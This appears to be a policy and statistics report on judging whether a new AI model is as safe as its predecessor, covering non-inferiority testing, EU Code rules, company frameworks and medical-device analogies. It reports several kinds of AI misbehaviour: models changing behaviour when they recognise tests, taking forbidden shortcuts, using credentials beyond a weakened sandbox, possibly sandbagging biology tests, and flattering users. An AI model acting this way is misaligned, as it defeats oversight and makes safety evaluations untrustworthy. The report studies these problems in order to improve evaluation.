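In a superiority test, the developer tries to show that the new model fails less often than the old one. In a non-inferiority test, it tries to show that the new model is not worse by more than a fixed amount. This amount, the non-inferiority margin *M*, is the largest worsening that would still count as "no worse", and the developer has to choose it before seeing the results. Both tests use the upper confidence limit for the difference between the failure rates:

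superiority: upper limit of (*p*B − *p*A) is below 0

non-inferiority: upper limit of (*p*B − *p*A) is below *M*

A finding of "no significant difference" satisfies neither condition. Suppose the margin is 0.1 percentage points and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to +0.3 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but B could still be worse by 0.3 points, three times the margin. A developer that accepted this result as proof of "no worse" would make release easier by testing less, because smaller tests produce wider intervals, which are more likely to include zero.

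The number of trials needed is large when failures are rare. Suppose that one model fails on 0.1% of tasks and the other on 0.2%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (this chance is the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none. The true difference then has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times its standard error, where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. For *n* independent trials per model, this gives

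*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*A(1 − *p*A) + *p*B(1 − *p*B)] / (*p*B − *p*A)²

= 7.84 × 0.002995 / 0.000001 ≈ 23,500

Testing each model on 1,000 tasks would produce about one failure in the better model and two in the worse. Even if the better model had none, the worse one would need six failures for the difference to be statistically significant. Such a test would have less than a 1% chance of detecting that the worse model fails twice as often.

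Tests with real users can leave the comparison uncertain too. Before launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI gave some users the new models and others the old ones, and compared how often each gave bad answers in sensitive conversations. OpenAI says the error bars were wide because the tests were small and such answers were extremely rare. Its result for GPT-5.1 Instant on self-harm and suicide was neutral, with low statistical confidence, so the model could have been somewhat better or worse than its predecessor.

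Astra's simulated coding work included 54,218 tasks, enough for its main comparison, because the formula requires about 30,000 tasks per model at the rates of serious flags OpenAI observed. Milder flags can be compared with far fewer tasks. OpenAI found them in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's, a difference that usually shows up with about 630 tasks per model. A developer with little time can therefore learn more from mild failures, provided that models with more mild failures also tend to have more serious ones.

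Pairing can also reduce the number of tasks needed. If the worse model failed on every task the better one failed on, plus an equal number of others, about 7,800 shared tasks would be enough instead of 23,500. If the two models' failures were unrelated, pairing would barely reduce the number.

A non-inferiority test needs fewer trials than a superiority test only if the margin is wide. If both models have a true failure rate of 0.1% and the margin is 0.1 percentage points, the developer needs about 15,700 tasks per model. At Model A's observed failure rate of 0.01%, with a margin that lets B fail up to twice as often, the developer needs about 157,000 tasks per model, five times A's whole record. B's 1,000 tasks without a failure could support a margin no tighter than about 0.3 percentage points, which is 30 times A's observed failure rate.

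A developer who sets the acceptable margin after seeing the results could make almost any result pass. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports they examined gave concrete conditions under which the report's conclusions about chemical and biological capabilities would have been wrong. A margin set in advance would be one such condition. It should depend on the harm, so a developer might accept a one-point increase in the rate of badly formatted tables but no detectable increase in deleted databases.

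### When one model recognises the test more often

Even identical conditions may not affect both models equally. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and it can change the model's behaviour. If a model recognises a share *a* of its tests, then

measured failure rate = *a* × (rate when aware) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose two models each fail 10% of the time in ordinary use and in tests they don't detect, but 2% of the time in tests they do detect. If the old model detects 20% of its tests, its measured failure rate is 8.4%. If the new one detects 60%, its measured failure rate is 5.2%. The new model looks much safer, even though both would fail equally often in ordinary use.

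Testers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by having another model read the first model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion. This misses suspicion that the model does not write down, so some developers also examine its internal activity. Recent results from both methods show more awareness in newer models.

| Newer and older model | Where testers looked | Newer | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
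| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Written reasoning, OpenAI's simulated coding work | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 | Written reasoning, Apollo Research's tests | 41.1% | 27.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5.1 | Internal activity, Anthropic's audits | 43% | 35% |

The rows use different tests and definitions, so readers can't use them to rank Astra against Mythos. The results also depend on the amount of reasoning. OpenAI reports that Apollo's figure for Astra rose to 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. The Mythos figures, from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), are the share of transcripts in which a model's internal activity suggested that evaluation awareness had affected a real choice. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to its system card, quoted by thezvi.

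How much awareness of being tested changes behaviour is less certain. cheema objects that Anthropic's latest system card gives little indication of the effect's size or direction. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported only modest effects. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of an old and a new version. In one exercise, Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, and Fable 5.1 did so in 57%. After the researcher added a line saying that the exercise was part of a benchmark, the rates fell to 7% for Fable 5.2 and 53% for Fable 5.1. The added line made the new version look much better by comparison, because the old version's rate went from less than twice the new one's to almost eight times it. The result is tentative because it comes from one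 exercise and a couple of days' work.

The effect of apparent monitoring varies between models too. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes an experiment in which ten mostly older models followed a rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers. The average difference ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, so a developer can't assume that the bias will cancel out when comparing two models.

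Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI researchers compared how often six models respected warnings, such as a denial of access, in a test and in similar cases from real coding work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they guessed the purpose correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test measured resistance to malicious instructions.

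The test cases were matched to real ones approximately, but the bias differed by as much as 27 points between models, enough to reverse a close comparison. Even so, OpenAI notes that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use.

Capability results may have the same problem. OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the newer model recognised the tests and held back, but the disagreement could also be because the two organisations used different tests.

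### What testers do about awareness

The simplest check is to repeat the comparison without the cases where a model seemed to know it was being tested. When OpenAI removed every simulated coding task in which either Astra or Sol mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on all tasks. Stated awareness is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's lead. Astra could still have recognized tests without saying so, and OpenAI also found that it was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning.

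Researchers can instead suppress the internal activity associated with a model's awareness of being tested. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model still did at least as well as its predecessors, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises a similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model became more willing to help with misuse but remained less misaligned than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This was a demanding comparison for the newer model because the older ones kept whatever benefit they got from awareness. Suppression may also affect other behaviour, and it requires access to the model's internals.

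Testers also try to make tests more realistic. For Astra, OpenAI took real coding conversations, kept everything before the last turn fixed, and had each model continue from there while another model simulated the tool responses. When a judge compared Astra's continuation with the original, it picked Astra's as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. OpenAI also finds that a test that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

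No method fully prevents models from recognizing tests, so developers add other evidence. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic therefore also considered monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use and outside tests. Its results suggest that test awareness doesn't fully explain good scores. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to confine a model), Mythos 5.1 used outside files or credentials in 21% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, although the two had almost the same awareness rates in Anthropic's audits.

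Test awareness could reduce the evidence in Model B's already short record. If B recognised half of its 1,000 tasks as tests and never fails when it recognises one, only the other 500 are evidence of how often it fails in ordinary use. The upper bound on its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test would then be 0.6% instead of 0.3%. Any of Model A's tasks that came from real use would not need this correction.

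### Equal failure rates and unequal risk

Two models can fail equally often and still cause very different amounts of harm:

expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × average damage per failure

Suppose A and B each do a million tasks a month and have a serious failure once in 10,000 tasks. Each will have about 100 serious failures a month. If each of A's failures costs $1,000, A's failures cost $100,000 in total. Now suppose a fifth of the tasks customers give B are long jobs with wide permissions, and a failure in one of these costs $50,000. Twenty such failures cost $1 million and the other 80 cost $80,000, so B causes almost 11 times as much damage as A. To do no more harm than A, B would have to fail only about once in 108,000 tasks.

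Developers encourage users to give newer models harder and longer tasks. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, and expected the same of Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model. But its launch advice for Fable 5, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, was to start with something too hard for earlier models. It suggested picking a job that would take a week, letting the model work automatically and checking back in the morning. A similar rate of misbehaviour is more dangerous in a long job that nobody is watching.

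Greater ability can also make the same misbehaviour more harmful. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through AISI's simulated company network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while Sol never did. A set-up error had given the models more initial access than AISI intended, and the test had neither the usual safeguards nor a security team trying to stop them. Still, if Sol and Astra attempted unauthorised attacks equally often, more of Astra's would probably succeed.

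A more capable model may detect its mistakes sooner, or safely complete a job that the older model would have failed. The developer should therefore measure damage as well as failure rates. It can report failures by severity and include those that occur on the harder tasks and with the wider permissions the newer model will have in use. It could also restrict the newer model to the older one's tasks and permissions, which would make equal failure rates more meaningful but give up much of the reason for the release. The older model has no useful failure rate on tasks it cannot do at all, so for those tasks the developer has to set an absolute limit on the harm it will accept.

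## Rules that let a new model rely on its predecessor's assessment

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed rules on how much of its assessment of Model A a developer must repeat for Model B. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models on the EU market, lets a developer do less for a new model that appears to add no material risk compared with an accepted one. The accepted model is called the safe reference model, and the new one is called a similarly safe or safer model.

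Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

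The chapter deals with systemic risks, which are large-scale harms made possible by the most advanced models' abilities. Developers must always consider four of them: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A deleted customer database would not normally count as a systemic risk, so Model A's three serious failures may have little bearing on whether it can be a reference.

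A developer makes the comparison separately for each risk. Model A could therefore be a safe reference for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

### What makes a model a safe reference

A developer can treat a model as a safe reference for a particular risk if all of these conditions hold:

- The model was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025. Otherwise, it must have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office must have its report.
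- The developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risk is unacceptable.

In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can meet the first condition without any of these steps. For example, GPT-4.1 could meet it even though it came out in April 2025 without a system card.

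The other two conditions still apply to such a model, but they may be easy to meet. The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about its own models, and the developer is less likely to have grounds for concern about a model that few people have examined.

A practical argument for the exception is that no developer could have completed the Code's assessment before the Code existed, so without the exception there would have been no reference models at the start. The exception will also matter less over time, because new leading models usually have higher benchmark scores than those of mid-2025 and so fail one of the tests for similarity. It will probably remain relevant longest for small, cheap models.

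The Code sets no minimum period of use for a safe reference model, so the model need not be long-tested. A newly assessed model can become a reference once the AI Office has its report, even if the public has never used it. Years of use would matter mainly because they would give people time to find grounds for concern.

A developer can also use another company's model as the reference, but this is difficult if the model's weights are secret. The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about an outside model only when the developer has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights.

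### Whether the new model is similar enough

The new model has to pass three tests against the reference:

- **Risk scenarios:** after looking for risks, the developer does not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- **Benchmark scores:** on relevant light-weight benchmarks, the new model's scores are all equal to or lower than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard a minor gain in capability that adds no material risk.
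- **Known differences:** the developer knows of no difference between the models that it could reasonably expect to add material risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

Model B would probably not meet the benchmark condition, because it scores higher than A. Its developer could argue that the gains are minor or that the benchmarks are not relevant to a particular risk. But the Code offers little relief from a new assessment for more capable successors, which are the most common kind. A smaller or cheaper version of A would be more likely to qualify.

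Two circulating texts of the Code differ on which benchmarks to use, and that choice can decide the result. The PDF requires "relevant" benchmarks, while the web edition, Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires them to measure both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. Under the web wording, a model with much better general scores would not qualify to rely on its predecessor's assessment, even if its biology scores were unchanged.

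Small benchmarks also make it hard to tell whether two models are equal. Suppose the reference and the new model would each answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run. On a benchmark with 200 questions, their scores could easily differ by almost 10 percentage points by chance. To reduce this chance difference to one point, the developer would need about 18,400 questions, assuming the two models' errors are unrelated.

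Chance differences matter more when a rule requires *all* of the new model's scores to be no higher than its predecessor's. If the developer ran ten independent benchmarks and allowed no margin of error, an equally capable model would have only about 1 chance in 1,000 of passing them all. The rule therefore needs some margin, but a wide one would also admit slightly more capable models.

Samwald and colleagues require developers to allow for measurement error and missing information by adding "a sufficiently wide safety margin", but give no figure. On a benchmark with 2,000 questions and scores near 60%, the new model would have to score about 2.5 points below the reference before the developer could be 95% confident that it was no more capable. The Code does not explain how to combine a safety margin of this kind, which requires a lower score, with the margin of error, which allows a slightly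 higher one.

A more basic weakness of the known-differences test is that a developer that has barely tested B's propensities will know of few differences from A. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the exemption as covering a model "already proven comparably safe", but the Code's test requires less than proof.

Two other requirements reduce this weakness. The safety margin also applies to known differences, so a developer with little information should be less willing to claim similarity. Developers must also run open-ended tests that could reveal unexpected behaviour. Even so, the developer is the one who first judges whether the models are similar, and a successful claim of similarity may exempt it from the outside tests most likely to show that the judgement was wrong.

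### What the developer gains

If the new model qualifies, the developer gains several exemptions:

- It does not need outside evaluators to test the model for that risk before release.
- It does not have to give outside evaluators free access to study that risk after release.
- It does not have to update its report to the AI Office every six months, provided that the model qualifies for every risk the developer identified.
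- It does not have to publish a summary of the report.

The exemption from outside testing before release could save the four weeks that the Code suggests for most evaluations. It also removes a source of results that the developer does not control. The developer must still evaluate the model, monitor it after release and report serious incidents. It must also explain to the AI Office why the reference model is safe and why the new model is similar enough.

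The public may never see that explanation. Developers send full reports to the AI Office and don't have to publish a summary for a qualifying model, so outsiders may not know that a developer used the exemption. This makes it hard for them to check how often the comparison turns out to be wrong.

The argument for these exemptions is that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk. In a statement accompanying the web edition, the chairs and vice-chairs say they wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The chairs cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years. Outside evaluators have limited time, and they would learn more from a new leading model than from another model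 weaker than one they had already examined.

Even if the new model fails the similarity tests, a developer does not have to repeat parts of a model's previous assessment that are "still appropriate". These might include tests of an output filter that has not changed. The Code gives no formula for reusing earlier work, unlike the statistical methods that assign a weight to old data.

If a deliberate change to a model on the market materially undermines the developer's reasons for accepting the model's risks, the developer must complete a new full assessment before making the change available. Samwald and colleagues list further post-training, additional tools and more computation per answer as examples of changes that could have this effect.

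### When the reference loses its status

A reference model can lose its status if new evidence suggests that its risk is unacceptable. A developer that relied on it then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the work it had skipped. A developer working at Anthropic's recent pace could release about three more models before that deadline.

Six months is too long if the reference has a dangerous fault that the new model may share, and the rules don't let the developer simply wait. A serious incident or near miss involving the reference also requires the developer to update the report on the new model within a reasonable time. If the new model's own risk becomes unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model.

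The extra time is therefore for cases where the original comparison no longer holds but the new model may still be safe. For example, someone might discover that tests of the reference model used a weak method of eliciting its abilities. The developer would need time to repeat the tests properly, but meanwhile people would be using a new model that perhaps nobody outside the company had tested for that risk.

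### When companies reassess their own models

Companies also have their own rules about when a new model needs another assessment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that links its safeguards to its models' capabilities, used to have the most precise one. Version 2.2, from May 2025, required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. Either of two conditions was enough:

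- Automated tests in risky fields showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, which measures training computation after adjusting for better methods.
- Six months of improvements from fine-tuning and other techniques had accumulated.

The six-month condition was crude, but it did not depend on anyone measuring small gains correctly. If Anthropic released a model every two months, it would have had to assess about every third one comprehensively, even if each was only slightly better than the last.

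Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this system with Risk Reports that cover the company's models together. When Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it discusses how the model changes the report's analysis. This could produce a better explanation than a pass or fail result, because Anthropic has to say which of its earlier conclusions still hold. But "significantly" leaves more to Anthropic's judgement than the earlier thresholds of a fourfold gain or six months did.

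The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every new frontier model that the company plans to release. It also covers changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply after those changes. It covers an incremental update or a distilled model if its capabilities increase by an unexpectedly large amount. An expected increase would not meet that condition, but it could still make the model a new frontier model. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so these conditions may change.

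The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

| Rule | What leads to a new assessment | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Fourfold gain in effective compute, or six months of improvements | Last comprehensively assessed model |
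| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Significantly greater capability leads to a discussion of what has changed | Models in the last Risk Report |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | New frontier model, major change in how it is offered, or unexpectedly large gain | Existing model and its reports |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New frontier model, meaningful new capability or material gain | Earlier version of the model |

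These rules depend mainly on capability. Most would not clearly require a new assessment if a model became more willing to break rules without becoming more capable. The 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users was a change of this kind. Companies usually test behaviour before an update even when their rules do not require it, but a rule is most useful when a company is in a hurry and might skip tests that aren't required. Under the EU Code, a material change in a model's propensities can also require a new full assessment.

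### What developers did

OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 relied partly on tests of an earlier checkpoint. Some safety tests used the release version, but the dangerous-capability tests and external red-teaming used a near-final one. OpenAI said that the base model had not changed and that later post-training had only improved how the model followed instructions and formats, so it judged that the earlier results still applied.

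Zvi Mowshowitz's criticism in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* is strongest for the capability results. A model that follows instructions better can also use its tools better and may complete a dangerous task that the earlier checkpoint failed. OpenAI may have been right that the difference was small, but readers could not check this without results from both checkpoints on some of the same tests.

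OpenAI did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1, saying that it was not a frontier model and so did not need a separate one. Johannes Heidecke later added that the model had no new ways of interacting with users and was not more intelligent than o3. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards were the industry's main tool for transparency but that companies were free to decide when to publish them.

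OpenAI had a good reason not to expect new dangerous capabilities, but that reason does not show that the new model behaved as well as its predecessor. In SplxAI's chatbot experiment, the new model did worse with the same prompt. A short card comparing the two models' behaviour could have warned customers about such differences.

OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests for GPT-5 pro, which is GPT-5 Thinking, the standard reasoning model, set to run several lines of reasoning in parallel. It considered the results for GPT-5 Thinking close enough to serve as a proxy.

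This is reasonable for refusals but less so for capabilities. Suppose the standard model solves a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. If the pro version made eight independent attempts and could always recognise a correct answer, it would succeed 57% of the time. OpenAI already treated GPT-5 Thinking as highly capable in biology and chemistry and had added safeguards, so the missing tests mattered more in areas such as cybersecurity, where OpenAI had concluded that the model was below its threshold for those safeguards.

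Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, less than three months after Claude Opus 4. Anthropic found that it met neither of the conditions for being "notably more capable", so the policy required no further testing. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway and published the results in an addendum to the Opus 4 system card. This took much less work than a full assessment and still let readers compare the two versions.

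OpenAI also published an addendum for GPT-5.1, which gave new safety results but relied on the GPT-5 card for much of the background. It compared GPT-5.1 Instant with two versions of its predecessor, and the two comparisons gave opposite results on mental health. This shows why a developer should say exactly which version it used as the reference. The Code helps here by requiring that a comparison between models use a single version of each.

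A developer can also apply one model's assessment results to another model that it releases at the same time, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Because those two share an underlying model, the case for doing this is stronger than for most comparisons between generations. It would be weaker if the two products had different safeguards or if customers gave one of them longer tasks with less supervision.

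### How small losses add up

Suppose a developer accepts an update if its refusal rate for harmful requests is at most one percentage point below the previous version's. The original model refuses 98% of them, and each of the next ten updates loses exactly one point.

| Version | Refusal rate | Change from previous version | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | | |
| Update 1 | 97% | −1 point | −1 point |
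| Update 2 | 96% | −1 point | −2 points |
| Update 5 | 93% | −1 point | −5 points |
| Update 10 | 88% | −1 point | −10 points |

Every update passes, but the last version answers 12% of harmful requests instead of 2%, six times as many. Statisticians who run drug trials call this effect biocreep. In general, if each update may lose up to *M* points, then

largest total loss after *k* updates = *k* × *M*

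Relative margins can be worse because they multiply. If each update is allowed to raise the rate of serious failure by 10%, ten updates can raise it to 2.6 times the original. If each is allowed to double the rate, ten updates can raise it to 1,024 times the original, which would take Model A's observed rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10.

These are worst cases. If each update were as likely to gain a point as to lose one, the typical change after ten updates would be about three points in either direction. In the comparisons between generations earlier in this report, improvements were about as common as declines, so steady losses are not inevitable. They are more likely if the developer keeps making the same kind of change, for example if, to please legitimate users, it makes each version refuse slightly less often.

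Small losses are also hard to detect one update at a time. With 1,000 harmful requests per version, the developer has only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between refusal rates of 98% and 97%. The same test would almost certainly detect a fall from 98% to 88% over ten updates, but only if the developer compared the tenth update with the original.

Successive capability gains have the same problem. The EU Code lets a developer disregard a minor gain that adds no material risk compared with the reference model. If each new model became the reference for the next, ten minor gains could add up to a major one without any comparison showing it.

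The Code is not entirely clear on whether it permits such a chain. To become a reference, a model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. If a similarly safe model loses its reference, its developer may have to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment. This suggests that the model had not completed the full assessment, so it could not yet be a reference itself. But the Code does not explicitly bar a similarly safe model from being a reference, and a developer could argue that its model had completed everything the Code required. The AI Office could settle the question with a sentence of guidance. US rules on medical devices, by contrast, have openly allowed chains of comparisons.

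### Comparing with a fixed ancestor

The simplest remedy is to compare every update with the same fully assessed ancestor. In the refusal example, the developer would allow a total loss of one percentage point from the original 98% across all updates. Update 2, at 96%, would break the rule. If the developer tested each version on 1,000 requests, it would have about a 75% chance of finding a statistically significant decline between the original and update 2, and about a 95% chance between the original and update 3.

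Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy already compared a new model's capability with that of the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment, so several small gains could add up to a fourfold gain and require a new assessment. A comparison with the previous release could have missed that total.

The developer should still compare each update with its immediate predecessor to see what current users will lose, since the comparison with the ancestor only limits the total loss.

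The highest of several scores is usually partly luck, so a developer who compares a new version with the best score of any earlier one, to make sure no improvement is lost, will tend to underrate the new version. If ten versions all had a true refusal rate of 98% and each faced a separate set of 1,000 requests, the highest score would on average be about 0.7 percentage points above the true rate, and an equally good new version would then look worse. The developer could avoid this by retesting the best-scoring earlier version alongside the new one.

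To use a fixed ancestor, the developer has to keep the whole system working, including its weights, system prompt, filters and tools, so that it can run alongside each update on new test items.

The ancestor also becomes less useful for comparison as its successors take on work it could not do. For that work, the developer needs a full assessment and an absolute limit. The Code's risk tiers work partly as absolute limits, because they set measurable capability levels that do not depend on the previous model's score.

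After a full assessment, the new model can become the ancestor for later updates. If the developer judged it only by its distance from the old ancestor, losses could accumulate again. With a one-point margin and a new ancestor after every third update, the score could still fall four points over ten updates. A fixed minimum, such as refusing at least 97% of harmful requests, would prevent this as long as the test stayed equally difficult.

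## What medical devices and aircraft show about inherited approval

Regulators of medical devices and aircraft have let new products rely on older approvals for decades. The maker compares its product with an approved one, and the regulator focuses on the differences. Products in both industries have failed after such comparisons, so there is some evidence of how well the comparisons work.

### Medical devices and their predicates

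Most medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with an older one, called the predicate. The maker must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "as safe and effective, that is, substantially equivalent, to a legally marketed device" (FDA, quoted in *2 studies note potential flaws in FDA device approvals*, Becker's Hospital Review).

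The two devices must have the same intended use. Any differences in their technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The maker may support its claim with laboratory tests and sometimes clinical tests. High-risk devices usually need premarket approval instead, which requires clinical trials.

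A predicate can have its own predicate, and the chain may go back to a device from before 1976. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how small differences in materials, power source or the part of the body treated can add up over repeated clearances, much as small losses in refusal rate can over ten updates. It names metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes among the failures that other researchers have blamed partly on this process.

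The evidence at the start of a chain can be hard to find. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked for public test results on 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two dated from before 1976 and had no safety information on the FDA's website. Six had no public summary, and the summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no details or results. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but outsiders could not check the evidence behind hundreds of later clearances.

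### Recalls among the descendants of recalled devices

US rules let a maker use a device as a predicate even after a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, for faults highly likely to harm or kill patients. Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, identified all 156 of the 510(k) devices with a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates they could trace, 56 (44.1%) had a predicate with a Class I recall.

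That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many devices with no recall also had recalled predicates. The researchers therefore also compared the descendants of recalled predicates with those of a matched group. The recalled devices had served as predicates for 265 others. Descendants of recalled predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 11.4.

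The study was observational, so the recalled predicates may not have caused the difference. Some kinds of device are riskier than others, and matching may not have fully accounted for this. A recall may also lead engineers to examine related devices more closely and find faults they would otherwise have missed. The result is good evidence that a predicate's recall is a warning sign, but it does not show how many recalls a ban on recalled predicates would prevent.

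Such a ban would also block many safe devices. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found Class I recalls for 11 of 3,194 plastic surgery devices with 510(k) clearance, or 0.3%. If a recalled predicate multiplied that rate by 6.4, to about 2.2%, a ban would block about 45 devices for each one that would later have had a Class I recall. Extra tests for devices with recalled predicates seem more sensible.

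A companion study supports this. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled, while those with older predicates were less likely to be recalled, according to MedTech Dive. The second result somewhat supports using a long-known product such as Model A as the reference, although the devices with older predicates may have had simpler designs.

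### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The maker of an AI-enabled device may want to retrain it often, and each significant change would ordinarily need a new submission. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three parts that the 2024 version set out:

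- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes that the maker plans.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will develop and test each change, and what result will permit it.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will reduce the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan lets it retrain the software on X-rays from more hospitals. Before releasing an update, it must test the software on 1,000 X-rays that show a collapsed lung and 1,000 that do not, all from hospitals that supplied no training data. The plan sets a separate requirement for X-rays from portable machines, which took 200 of the 1,000 that show a collapsed lung.

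| Test | Required | Result | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs detected | 95% lower bound of at least 90% | 930 of 1,000 (lower bound about 92%) | Yes |
| Other X-rays correctly cleared | 95% lower bound of at least 85% | 880 of 1,000 (lower bound about 86%) | Yes |
| Collapsed lungs detected on portable X-rays | At least 88% | 170 of 200 (85%) | No |

The company can't release this update under the plan. It can keep the old version or ask the FDA to authorise the new one separately. If it released the update anyway, the FDA could take legal action, including seizing the product. If it retrained the software, it should test it on new X-rays, because repeated attempts on the same ones could eventually succeed by luck.

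Setting the requirements first prevents the company from looking at the 93% overall detection rate and then deciding that portable machines don't matter. A plan covers only the changes it describes, so the company would probably need a new submission if it wanted the software to detect pneumonia as well. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the current guidance includes a flowchart for such decisions.

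The 2024 guidance also explains a rule that limits gradual drift. A maker that uses this software as a predicate must compare its own device with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes later made under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. The reviewed version serves the same purpose as the fixed ancestor that a developer could use to limit losses over a series of model updates.

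*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that recalls of AI-enabled devices were uncommon but came mostly soon after clearance and in products without clinical validation. The study left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so it may have missed some of the problems that a change plan is meant to prevent.

### The changed product rule and the Boeing 737 MAX

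Aircraft manufacturers need a type certificate, the regulator's approval of a design. A manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft can often amend the old certificate instead of applying for a new one. In 2000, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote its rule for such changes because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more aircraft with multiple changes to earlier ones, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000).

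Under the rule, in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the change and the areas it affects must meet the safety requirements in force when the manufacturer applies. The manufacturer may use older requirements in three cases:

- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the area in question.
- Meeting the newer requirement would add little to safety or would be impractical.

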